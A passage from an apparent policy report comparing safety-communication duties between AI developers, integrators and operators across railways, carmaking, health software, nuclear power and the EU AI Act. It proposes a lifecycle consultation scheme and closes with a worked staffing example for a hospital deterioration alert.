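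ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and a supplier that share the development of a safety-related part to sign a *development interface agreement*. Each company names a safety manager, and the agreement sets out which company will do each piece of safety work, such as analysing hazards or testing the finished part, and which documents they will exchange. If either company finds a safety problem during development, it must tell the other, and they decide who will deal with it.

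For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the carmaker might agree to describe the roads, speeds and weather in which the car will operate. The supplier might agree to report how often the system misses a pedestrian in each of those conditions, and to discuss any change to the training data before making it. Discussing changes in advance is consultation, and the rest of the agreement makes it easier because each company already knows whom to call.

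ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, so the usual penalty for refusing to sign an agreement is the loss of a customer. This penalty works well when the carmaker is larger than the supplier, but badly when the supplier is a large AI laboratory. Feakins and colleagues found that a carmaker cannot compel such a laboratory to follow the carmaker's practices. A supplier that develops a part before it has a customer, as developers of general-purpose models usually do, also has nobody to sign an agreement with.

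### Shared hazards on European railways

On EU railways, an organisation cannot declare a shared hazard controlled on its own. Regulation 402/2013 makes the organisation that wants to change the railway, called the proposer, responsible for managing the risks. The proposer first decides whether the change is significant, considering factors such as how new and complex it is and how bad a failure could be. If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and enters them in a hazard record. When it needs a safety measure that only another organisation can carry out, the two must look for a solution together. The hazard counts as controlled only after the other organisation has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on what to do.

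Suppose a train company wants to install cameras that use AI to spot obstacles on the line. Trees beside one curve block the view, and only the organisation that owns the track can cut them back. The train company cannot assign this work to the track owner without its agreement. The track owner has to consider the risk and accept the job, or the two have to choose another measure, such as a lower speed on the curve. An independent body then assesses whether the train company has managed the risks properly. If the change needs official authorisation, the regulator will want to see that assessment before trains can run.

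The regulation also requires anyone who discovers that a safety measure is inadequate to tell the proposer, who must tell the organisation responsible for the measure. That organisation must inform everyone affected, including the users of any other system where it knows the same measure is in place. Under such a rule, the equipment's maker would have had to tell other operators about the fading helicopter warnings.

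The proposer can avoid most of this procedure by deciding that a change is not significant, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to do so. To limit this risk, the regulation requires the proposer to consider recent safety-related changes that it also judged insignificant. A similar rule would be useful for AI models, because a series of small updates can add up to a large change in behaviour, much as successive changes made MCAS more powerful.

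### England's two standards for health software

England has one safety standard for the manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that put it into use, such as hospitals, DCB0160. The 2018 versions of both require a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), a hazard log and a safety case report. In its report, a hospital considers how its staff will use the product, what other software it will connect to and whether the manufacturer's suggested precautions are realistic. The hospital's clinical safety officer has to approve its safety case before the product goes live.

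An AI tool that sorts referrals by urgency shows why both reports are needed. The manufacturer might ask for a nurse to check every referral the tool marks as routine. The hospital may know it has no nurse available on Sundays. It would then have to find one, switch the tool off at weekends or choose another product.

A hospital must approve the product before using it, but the exchange leading up to approval is closer to notification than to consultation, because the design is usually complete by the time the hospital receives the manufacturer's report. A hospital can object and refuse to use the product, but one hospital's refusal may not persuade the manufacturer to change it. The arrangement also depends on each hospital having a clinician with enough time to read the report closely.

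### How nuclear operators share experience

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Operators report faults and near misses to INPO, whose staff decide which ones matter to other plants and send out reports that may include recommendations. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and employees from other plants visits each site and checks, among other things, whether the plant has acted on those recommendations.

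INPO is a private body and cannot fine anyone, but it rates each plant. The companies' chief executives see the ratings, which can affect a plant's insurance costs. Executives pay attention partly because a serious accident at one plant could lead to restrictions on all of them. In the disclosure condition, that prospect raises the share of the loss each operator expects to bear, making it more willing to help the others. An accident with one hospital's AI software would probably not threaten every other hospital in the same way.

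The table sorts all these arrangements by the kind of duty they create.

| Arrangement | Who must tell or ask whom | Kind of duty | Consequence of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5.57 | A company that finds a hazard tells whoever can deal with it | Notification | A fine or action against the company's certificate |
| Safety-critical disclosure (proposed) | An aircraft manufacturer tells the FAA | Notification, with planned reviews | None until the FAA adopts the rule |
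| MSG-3 | The manufacturer, airlines and regulators agree on maintenance | Consultation, then a gate | The manufacturer needs another approved method before delivery |
| Development interface agreement | A carmaker and a supplier agree on tasks and information | Consultation by contract | A lost customer |
| EU Regulation 402/2013 | The proposer and other organisations agree on shared hazards | Joint decision and a gate | The hazard stays open |
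| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A manufacturer gives its safety case to a hospital, which writes its own | Notification, then a gate | The hospital should not start using the product |
| INPO | Nuclear operators share events and act on recommendations | Notification, with inspections | A poor rating and perhaps dearer insurance |

### Legal protection for shared information

Operators share more when they do not expect their reports to become public. US law generally prevents the FAA from releasing safety information that companies submit voluntarily. The FAA told Congress that airlines have voluntarily submitted more than 30 million digital flight records. In 2025 the FAA also proposed to protect information it receives from the U.S. Aviation Safety Team and its members.

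A compulsory report may lose this protection. If section 5.57 requires a company to report a hazard to the FAA because the agency could deal with it, the FAA may have to release the report, with trade secrets removed, to anyone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the company is required to tell only a supplier but chooses to tell the FAA as well, its report to the FAA remains protected.

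Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly protecting compulsory reports from release. Large manufacturers must now send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential safety reports every six months. According to FAA guidance, these summaries are exempt from release although they are compulsory. Nuclear operators gained similar protection in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily, because INPO did not normally publish them.

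Confidentiality also has a drawback for safety, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone acted on reports they cannot see. One compromise is to keep individual reports confidential but publish how many there were, how long the recipients took to respond and how many led to a change.

### Falling accident rates

The strongest case for cooperation in aviation is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its members, who include airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, study accidents and flight data together and agree on improvements, which they mostly adopt voluntarily. In the late 1990s the team aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. The usual estimate is that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

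Not all of that fall was due to CAST. During those years, airlines also replaced old aircraft with more reliable ones, regulators required new equipment that warns crews about high ground, and pilots trained in better simulators. Even the FAA, a member of CAST, has credited new aircraft and regulations along with the team's work.

CAST's share of the fall in risk depends heavily on what would have happened without the team. If other improvements would have reduced the risk by 8% a year anyway, they would have cut it to 43% of its original level over ten years, and CAST would account for the further drop to 17%. If they would have reduced it by 16% a year, they would account for practically the whole fall. Nobody can observe the true figure. Accident rates fell in other parts of the world too, but those regions are a poor comparison because their airlines bought many of the same aircraft and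 could learn from the same American findings.

It is also hard to separate the effects of communication from those of equipment. Terrain warning systems save lives by alerting the crew, whether or not the airline has spoken to anyone. But airlines may have installed them sooner, or used them better, because CAST's members had studied crashes together and agreed that preventing flights into high ground was a priority. Communication could therefore deserve some credit for such equipment, but accident statistics do not show how much.

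Nuclear power has a more frequent event to count, the unplanned automatic shutdown. American reactors averaged about seven a year each in 1980 and less than one a year by the 2000s. INPO used this rate as one of its performance measures, and a fall this large is very unlikely to be chance. However, the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. The trend is consistent with INPO having helped, but it would look much the same if the NRC's rules and the operators' financial incentive had been the main causes.

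### Warnings that existing systems missed

A long period without accidents can also hide a warning that nobody has acted on. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Then an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The industry was good at collecting data by then, but nobody had used these records to change a route before the collision.

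The nuclear industry had a similar failure in 2002, though nobody was injured. Workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had warned all operators about such corrosion in 1988, and INPO had been inspecting plants for two decades. Davis-Besse had been receiving other plants' warnings, but its managers let the acid build up for years. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience properly.

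## What AI law and official guidance now require of each party

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive law on AI. It sets duties for companies that supply AI systems and for organisations that use them. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, postponing many of these duties and adding to what one company must tell another.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

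Most of the relevant duties concern *high-risk* systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of the first kind and the safety of transport infrastructure as an example of the second.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Annex III rules were due in August 2026, but European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management,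 in October 2026 and are still working on the others.

Several of the industries discussed so far are largely outside these rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that very little of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in aircraft, cars, trains and the other products listed in Section B of Annex I. Military systems such as Patriot are exempt altogether. The Act does cover medical devices, but the Commission can limit requirements where existing product law protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

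### Providers and deployers

The Act divides companies mainly into providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. (The Act also uses "operator", but as a general term that includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors.)

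Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds it into a program that shuts off a waterworks' chlorine pump when the readings look dangerous, and a water utility runs the program. Under the Act, the laboratory (the developer) is the provider of the model, the software company (the integrator) is the provider of a high-risk system, and the utility (the operator) is the deployer. The Act has no separate category for the control-room staff, who are the end users.

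A company can also become a provider by changing somebody else's product. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, lists three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the software company bought an office assistant meant for drafting emails and connected it to the chlorine pump, it would become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose. If the utility's own engineers made the connection, the utility would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

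What counts as a substantial modification is less clear. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Lawyers could argue either way if the utility rewrites the program's system prompt so that it tolerates slightly higher chlorine readings, or if a new version of the underlying model behaves differently in a few rare cases. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that contribute to a system). The Commission does not appear to have published either by mid-September 2026.

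By contrast, a company that modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the model's provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An integrator can therefore be fully responsible for a high-risk system without having a model provider's duties for the model inside it.

Companies may also disagree about whether a system is high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that predicts when a waterworks pump will need maintenance might be a safety component only if there is no backup pump.

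The provider first judges whether its system is high-risk, although the utility knows more about its pumps. Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments* reports that self-assessment is the foundation of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a company cannot escape the rules by splitting its product into parts that look harmless. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this also applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

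### What developers owe integrators

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help integrators meet their own obligations. Because this duty falls on the model's developer, it probably helps carmakers too, even though the high-risk rules do not cover cars directly.

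The duty has two limits. Developers may protect trade secrets, so an integrator might learn that a model does badly on old sensor data but not why. Developers of most open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks. Chae and colleagues found that the safety documentation of popular open-weight models often contained only general warnings. Integrators will still depend on what the developer chooses to publish for many of these models.

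Article 25 gives integrators more help when they turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, which probably reduces the share of any loss it expects to bear and therefore its reason to volunteer a warning. It must still cooperate with the new provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, which compares the old and new texts, shows that the original Act already required cooperation and "necessary information". The Omnibus spelled out three things that this includes where relevant:

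- technical documentation good enough to check compliance
- known limitations and ways the system fails
- access to the system for testing.

The original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The seller of the office assistant could do so with a sentence in its terms of use. That sentence would usefully warn the software company, but if the company connected the assistant to the pump anyway, the seller would not have to explain how the assistant fails.

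A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. It resembles the development interface agreement that carmakers sign with their suppliers, except that it is a legal requirement. An integrator that cannot persuade a large laboratory to negotiate could at least point out that the law requires both of them to have an agreement.

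The laboratory could still offer every customer the same standard terms. The Act allows the Commission to recommend template terms, but companies would be free to ignore them. It is also unclear how the requirement would work for an open-source model that anyone can download. The paragraph exempts other open-source tools but not general-purpose models, and a developer can hardly negotiate with thousands of companies it doesn't know.

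### What providers and operators tell each other

When a provider designs a high-risk system, it must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, and the "presumable context" of use. That article does not require the provider to ask deployers about either. The provider of the chlorine program could presume that a technician is always on site, even though the utility has one technician covering four sites at night.

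The provider must then supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* says that these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is close to Grice's maxims. They must include:

- the system's purpose and its tested accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a danger, including foreseeable misuse
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people and what input data it needs
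- changes the provider has already planned
- how people should oversee the system
- what maintenance and software updates it needs.

The second item should make many assumptions of use explicit. In the chlorine example, the instructions might warn that the program becomes unreliable when a sensor has not been cleaned for more than 30 days. The provider can warn only about circumstances it knows about or can foresee.

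The provider may also specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a technician confirm every pump restart within five minutes. On EU railways, a company cannot assign a safety measure to another organisation without its agreement. The AI Act does not require the utility's agreement, so the utility would have to find the staff, choose another product or go without one.

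The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the utility's duties as a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and appoint competent people to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the article does not require it to ask for their views on the system's safety.

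After a serious incident, the provider must also report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. To meet these deadlines, a provider may send an incomplete report first. The provider must investigate the incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

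Near misses are harder to classify. A serious incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, a serious injury, major damage or a breach of fundamental rights. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 hurt nobody and would probably not have qualified, even if an AI system had caused it. The plant would then have had to report it only if someone judged that the system might be dangerous. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis of the original Act, criticises the threshold for seriousness as vague.

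Providers also need to hear about ordinary faults. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in service, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 tells deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". A busy hospital could easily decide that a week of slightly odd results isn't relevant. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. If it publishes on that date, providers would have three months to use the template before the Annex III rules begin.

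### Guidance for industrial control systems

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plant, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to demand information from their vendors, who may be integrators or developers. Besides asking to hear about signs of bad advice or inappropriate actions, operators should seek:

- a contract that requires the vendor to give explicit details of the product's AI features
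- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components, and information on where its AI models come from and run
- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can work without a constant internet connection
- control over when to switch AI features on or off.

The list of components would help with tracing models' origins, which Ajibode and colleagues found was done poorly. An operator that knew which model its product contained could tell when a warning about that model applied to it. Being able to switch off AI features would help even without a warning.

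CISA also advises operators to hold regular review sessions with vendors and others to discuss results and address concerns. These sessions are the closest thing in its guidance to consultation after a system is in service. CISA recommends that operators agree on each company's responsibilities and include vendors in oversight from development through operation. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

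The guidance states that all actions under it are voluntary, and it is addressed to operators, so a vendor that refuses to answer breaks no rule. A national electricity company may be able to insist on these terms, but a small waterworks buying one product probably can't. It could still use the list to compare vendors.

### AI in aviation

Aviation regulators are adapting their existing certification systems to AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it expected the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to reach aviation through later rules on aircraft, drones and air traffic management. EASA had written guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and was already applying that guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements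 for an unusual design.

EASA planned to carry over part of the Act, including the duty to provide instructions for use but not the duties in Articles 25 and 26, which cover cooperation between suppliers and reports from deployers. If later rules follow this plan, communication between aviation companies about AI will depend mainly on aviation's existing duties. In the United States, the FAA's duty to notify whoever can fix a hazard does not depend on the technology, so it presumably covers AI.

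Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that AI tools for safety analysis still lack clearly defined routes to certification and approval. The discussion paper is based on a two-day forum of about 240 aviation professionals and an earlier webinar. It recommends introducing the tools in stages, following EASA's guidance as it develops, and rechecking each model wherever an airline or airport wants to use it, because a model that works at one airport may not work at another. It also found support for designing tools with the people who will use them. These are participants' views about tools that help safety staff, and they may not apply to AI that controls an aircraft.

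### How much of this is consultation

The table classifies the Act's main provisions on communication between the parties, along with its main gate.

| Provision | Who must tell or ask whom | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider gives the deployer instructions | Notification |
| Article 16 | The provider completes a compliance assessment before release | Gate |
| Article 25, original provider | The original provider informs the new one and gives it access for testing | Notification, with cooperation |
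| Article 25, written agreement | A supplier and the provider agree on information and help | Consultation by contract |
| Article 26, dangers and incidents | The deployer tells the provider and the authorities | Notification |
| Article 26, workplaces | An employer tells its workers | Notification |
| Article 53 | The model's developer gives integrators documentation | Notification |
| Article 72 | The provider collects data, some of it from deployers | Notification, partly voluntary |
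| Article 73 | The provider tells the authorities | Notification |

Seven of the nine are mainly notification, which supports the hypothesis that most current duties run one way. The count is crude, because someone else might divide the articles differently, and "cooperation" could involve a good deal of discussion. The written agreement comes closest to consultation, but it covers what the supplier will provide and need not give the integrator a say in whether the supplier replaces a model. The gate does not depend on the operator's answer either, since the provider or an independent body carries out the assessment.

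One good reason to rely on notification is that it is fast. A provider with two days to report a failure at a waterworks has no time to consult its customers. The A320 repair also showed how well a clear instruction can work. Another reason is that notification makes it easier to assign responsibility. If a hospital had formally accepted a design, the provider might later try to blame the hospital. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives clear accountability as one purpose of incident reports, alongside early warning.

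The most practical objection to consultation is that there are too many integrators, but the strength of that objection depends on how often the parties talk. If a laboratory had 5,000 integrators, made four major changes a year, and sent two employees to an hour's call with each integrator before each change, the calls would take 40,000 staff hours a year, or about 23 full-time jobs. A leading laboratory could afford that, though preparing for the calls and answering objections would add to the cost. It might not be able to afford to consult every integrator about every minor update.

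The main argument against relying on notification is that senders can pass on only what they know and consider important. Boeing's letters to MD-11 operators met the requirement to send a message, but they repeated a mistaken conclusion. Similarly, a provider that assumes the wrong context of use can write clear, complete instructions that don't fit the utility's actual waterworks. The utility might spot the mistake when the instructions arrive, but by then the provider has finished the design and may have hundreds of other customers. The arguments from speed are also weaker here, because companies usually plan a new product or a replacement model months ahead.

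One-way duties can encourage each party to leave safety to the other. Writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes a common misconception among them: "That is the vendor's job". This is one person's experience with an unstated number of organisations, but it fits the UPS case, where the airline relied on the manufacturer's judgement and the manufacturer relied on the airline's inspections.

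### Evidence of the rules' effects

A legal text can establish what a company must send, but not whether anyone reads it or whether fewer people get hurt. Babcock & Wilcox's legal duty to report defects did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. For high-risk AI systems, there is no record of results to examine yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives December 2027 as the earliest date for deployers' duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says the incident-reporting article formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But that article applies to providers of high-risk systems, whose other duties have not started, so it has presumably produced few reports. When reports increase, this may mean only that companies have begun to send them.

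The duty on developers of general-purpose models is easier to study because it has applied since August 2025. Researchers could ask integrators whether documentation has improved since then, and compare models covered by the duty with exempt open-source models. If documentation improved only for the covered models, the law would be a plausible cause, although the two groups of developers differ in other ways. As with Ontario's surgical checklists, better documentation would not prove that anyone was safer.

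## How mandatory consultation could be arranged at each stage of a system's life

No current law requires developers, integrators and users to consult one another throughout an AI system's life, but railways, aviation, carmaking and health care already have most of the necessary rules. The arrangement below combines those rules. No regulator has adopted it as a whole and nobody has tested it, so a pilot might well change the details, especially the deadlines.

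At the concept stage, aviation engineers can write a *concept of operations*, which sets out what each party needs from a system and where it will work. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes starting with one for aviation AI, and MITRE advises developers to ask first whether the problem needs AI. The requirements stage could follow *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French defence and aerospace company Thales. It calls for a description of every foreseeable operating condition, because engineers can validate a system only for its intended use. Developers could also apply MITRE's advice at this stage by setting minimum performance at the start, taking into account the views of everyone affected. Development could be modelled on the agreements that carmakers sign with their suppliers.

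The arrangements for integration and change are based mainly on EU railway law, specifically the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). Those for release adapt England's paired standards for health software and add an answer from end users. The reporting chain for operation comes from *ATA Spec 119 Continuous Monitoring of Maintenance Instructions* (2014), a voluntary standard from Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade association. The arrangements for retirement respond to Kim's finding that most integrators replaced a withdrawn model only after the shutdown.

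The periods of 30 and 60 days come from the rules for US passenger railways, which must consult their employees about safety plans. Under *49 CFR § 270.107* (2023) and the section after it, employees who disagree with a plan have 30 days to write to the regulator, and the railway must file any amendment 60 days before it takes effect. The shorter periods in the table are guesses at what a hospital or a factory could manage.

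| Stage and decision | Who consults whom | Material | Time to answer | What they record | Who decides if they disagree | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concept:** whether to use AI, and for what | The operator consults end users and possible integrators | Concept of operations | 30 days | Needs, objections and the case for using AI | The operator | Buying or building the system |
| **Requirements:** acceptable errors and workload | The integrator consults the operator, end users and the developer | Operating conditions and draft limits | 30 days | Assumptions of use, each with an owner | The integrator, but it cannot give the operator a task without its agreement | Detailed design |
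| **Development:** how to test the model | The developer consults a group of integrators | Intended uses, known failures and test plan | 30 days | Tests the group asked for, and reasons for refusing any | The developer | Final tests |
| **Integration:** who controls each shared hazard | The integrator consults the developer and the operator | Hazard log and tests of the combined system | 30 days | Who has accepted each hazard | The integrator, but nobody has to accept a hazard | Any trial that affects people |
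| **Release:** whether to use the system at this site | The operator consults end users and the integrator | Safety case and results of a silent trial | 14 days | Objections and replies | The operator's safety officer | Live use |
| **Operation:** what to do about a problem | End users tell the operator, which consults the integrator, which consults the developer | Reports of faults and near misses | 1 day if someone could get hurt, otherwise 14 | Report, answer and action | The operator on continued use; the integrator or developer on the repair | The affected function, if it is dangerous |
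| **Change:** whether and when to alter something | The party making the change consults those who depend on it | List of changes, test results and access to the new version | 30 days, within 60 days' notice | Why the change is or is not significant; objections and replies | The party making the change, but each operator decides whether to use the result | The switch to the new version |
| **Retirement:** when to withdraw something | The party withdrawing it consults those who depend on it | Proposed date and possible replacements | 60 days | Who still depends on it, and their fallback | The party withdrawing it | The shutdown, for up to a year |

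If a general-purpose model is already finished by the concept stage, the developer has to consult integrators about the next version. An integrator that joins late can request only information and extra tests.

### Disagreement, silence and blame

In almost every row, the party that would normally make the decision still makes it, but first answers objections in writing. Similarly, under EU railway law, a company that wants to change the railway may reject part of an independent assessor's report, but it must justify and document its reasons.

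Under the US passenger railway rule, a railway submitting its safety plan must also list any known disagreements with its employees and explain why it thinks they failed to agree. The employees can send their own statement directly to the regulator, which must consider it when reviewing the plan. An AI regulator could give hospitals the same right. A hospital that thought its supplier had dismissed a hazard could then give the regulator its own account of the disagreement.

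On EU railways, a company proposing a change can assign work to another organisation only if that organisation agrees. If they cannot agree, the company has to find another solution. Under the same rule, an integrator could not settle an argument by writing "a nurse will check every alert" in the manual, as the AI Act would probably allow. Without the hospital's agreement, it would have to redesign the product, limit its use or find a hospital with enough nurses.

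The arrangement also needs a rule for parties that do not reply, or one company could block a product by not answering. Where only notification is required, the work can go ahead without a reply. At a gate, an independent assessor could decide after the deadline whether the evidence is good enough without the missing answer. The record should show that the party did not reply, rather than that it consented. Any hazard that only that party can control stays open.

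Hospitals may worry that answering a consultation will make them share the blame for an accident. The arrangement should state that a party takes on responsibility only for hazards it has explicitly accepted. Even then, a hospital's answer could be used in court as evidence that it knew of a danger, so its lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. US passenger railways have some protection against this. The section of the regulations before the consultation rule generally keeps information that a railway compiles solely for its safety programme out of lawsuits over injuries, deaths and property damage, though prosecutors and regulators can still use it. This may make it harder for injured people to prove what the company knew.

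### Which systems need gates

Gates delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, so only some systems should have them. The EU's test for whether a railway change is significant is a good starting point. Besides the factors already mentioned, such as how bad a failure could be, it considers whether anyone can monitor the change and step in, and whether the organisation can go back to the old system. The regulation leaves it to experts to weigh these factors. If a change affects safety but is not significant, the company only needs to document why it is not significant. A reasonable rule for AI would require gates where an error could kill or seriously injure someone and the people using the system could not reliably catch it in time. A program that shuts off a waterworks' chlorine pump would need gates at integration, release and each significant change. So would a hospital alert, because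 staff may come to rely on it and check less often themselves.

Notification would be enough for a program that predicts when a pump needs maintenance, if there is a backup pump, and for software that drafts notes for a doctor to read and sign. But if another program starts to act on those notes before the doctor has read them, the hospital has a new system, which may need a gate.

Air traffic control rules partly address the problem of companies calling every change insignificant. According to EUROCONTROL's *Notification* (2019), a service provider planning a change to its operational system must notify the regulator, which can ask for more information and decide for itself whether to review the safety argument. The provider must also inform other providers and, where feasible, affected aviation companies. An AI regulator could require a short notice of every change to a system that has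 gates, then check a random sample of the changes the company judged insignificant.

### Integration

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Presentation on clarification note on safe integration* (2022) says that safe integration covers the entire life of a system, from design to disposal. Engineers often consider only whether two parts connect technically, which the presentation calls a common misunderstanding. For example, an alert could exchange data perfectly with a hospital's records and still fail on a ward where nurses enter their observations two hours late.

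*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the plan for a study at a 605-bed American hospital, divides a deterioration alert into a model, a way of delivering its predictions and a routine for the staff who respond. Doctors there moved between many units and read records on mobile devices, while nurses spent most of the day in one unit with a computer on wheels. An integrator that did not know this could easily send an urgent message to someone far from the patient.

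The consultation could proceed as follows:

1. The integrator writes down who is involved and what each party will do, which is also the first step under the EU railway regulation.
2. Each party lists the ways its own part could fail and what it assumes about the others.
3. They go through every connection together, asking what would happen if the information were missing, late, wrong or repeated.
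4. They agree on who will control each hazard, and that party accepts it in the hazard log.
5. The integrator tests the whole system, including the failures on the list, and shows the others the results.

To address the late observations, the hospital might agree to have nurses enter vital signs at the bedside. If it refused, the integrator could make the alert show the age of its data, or leave that ward out.

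Trade secrets are most likely to cause trouble at the second step. A developer can usually describe how its model fails without saying why, for example by reporting that it often overlooks symptoms in notes with many abbreviations. If integrators need more, an independent assessor could read the detailed test results in confidence and tell them whether the developer's summary is fair. Similarly, US passenger railways leave their detailed hazard analysis out of the safety plan but show the results to the regulator on request. An assessor who has never worked on the ward may not know which details matter, so the integrator should be able to send questions through the assessor.

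A large developer might still refuse. One integrator has little power to change its mind, but a gate would prevent every integrator from releasing a product for that use until that integrator had the information or an adequate safeguard. The developer would then lose a whole market instead of one customer. A drawback of the proposal is that the developer might accept that loss and forbid medical use in its terms, which would leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from.

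The second hospital to buy a product should not have to repeat everything the first one did. Under the EU regulation, another assessor has to accept an earlier assessment if the system will work under the same conditions and the same standard of acceptable risk applies. For the alert, the second hospital could concentrate on differences such as staffing and records software. This works only if assessments are similarly thorough, and the European Union Agency for Railways reports that assessments vary in completeness, which makes them hard to recognise elsewhere.

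### Release: an alert for deteriorating patients

Suppose an integrator uses a general-purpose model to build an alert that reads patients' notes and vital signs and tells nurses which patients may be getting worse. A hospital is deciding whether to switch it on. The calculation behind that decision requires five numbers, which are split among three parties.

| Number | Value | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
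| Patients the alert checks each day | 1,000 | The hospital |
| Patients who deteriorate | 2%, or 20 | The hospital, from its records |
| Deteriorating patients the alert detects | 85%, or 17 | The integrator, from its tests |
| Other patients who set off a false alarm | 10%, or 98 | The integrator, from its tests |
| Alerts the nurses can answer | 60 | The nurses and their managers |

The nurses would get 115 alerts a day, 17 of them correct, but they can answer only 60. The hospital should therefore not release the alert until it changes the staffing or the threshold (the risk score that sets off an alert). The integrator could truthfully advertise 85% detection without knowing about this problem, and the nurses could not foresee it without the integrator's numbers. The developer has none of the five numbers, but it can change two of them by updating its model.

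If the hospital went ahead anyway and the nurses answered 60 alerts at random, they would reach only about nine of the 17 patients. If a higher threshold cut detection to 70% and false alarms to 4.5%, the nurses would get 58 alerts, 14 of them correct, and could answer them all. The alert would have a lower advertised detection rate but would help about five more patients a day.

Keeping the original threshold would require more staff, because the extra 55 alerts, at 15 minutes each, would take almost 14 hours a day, or nearly two eight-hour shifts. The integrator could also try to improve the product, but it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 4.4% to keep 85% detection with only 60 alerts. The hospital can choose between these options only if the integrator provides detection and false-alarm rates for a range of thresholds.

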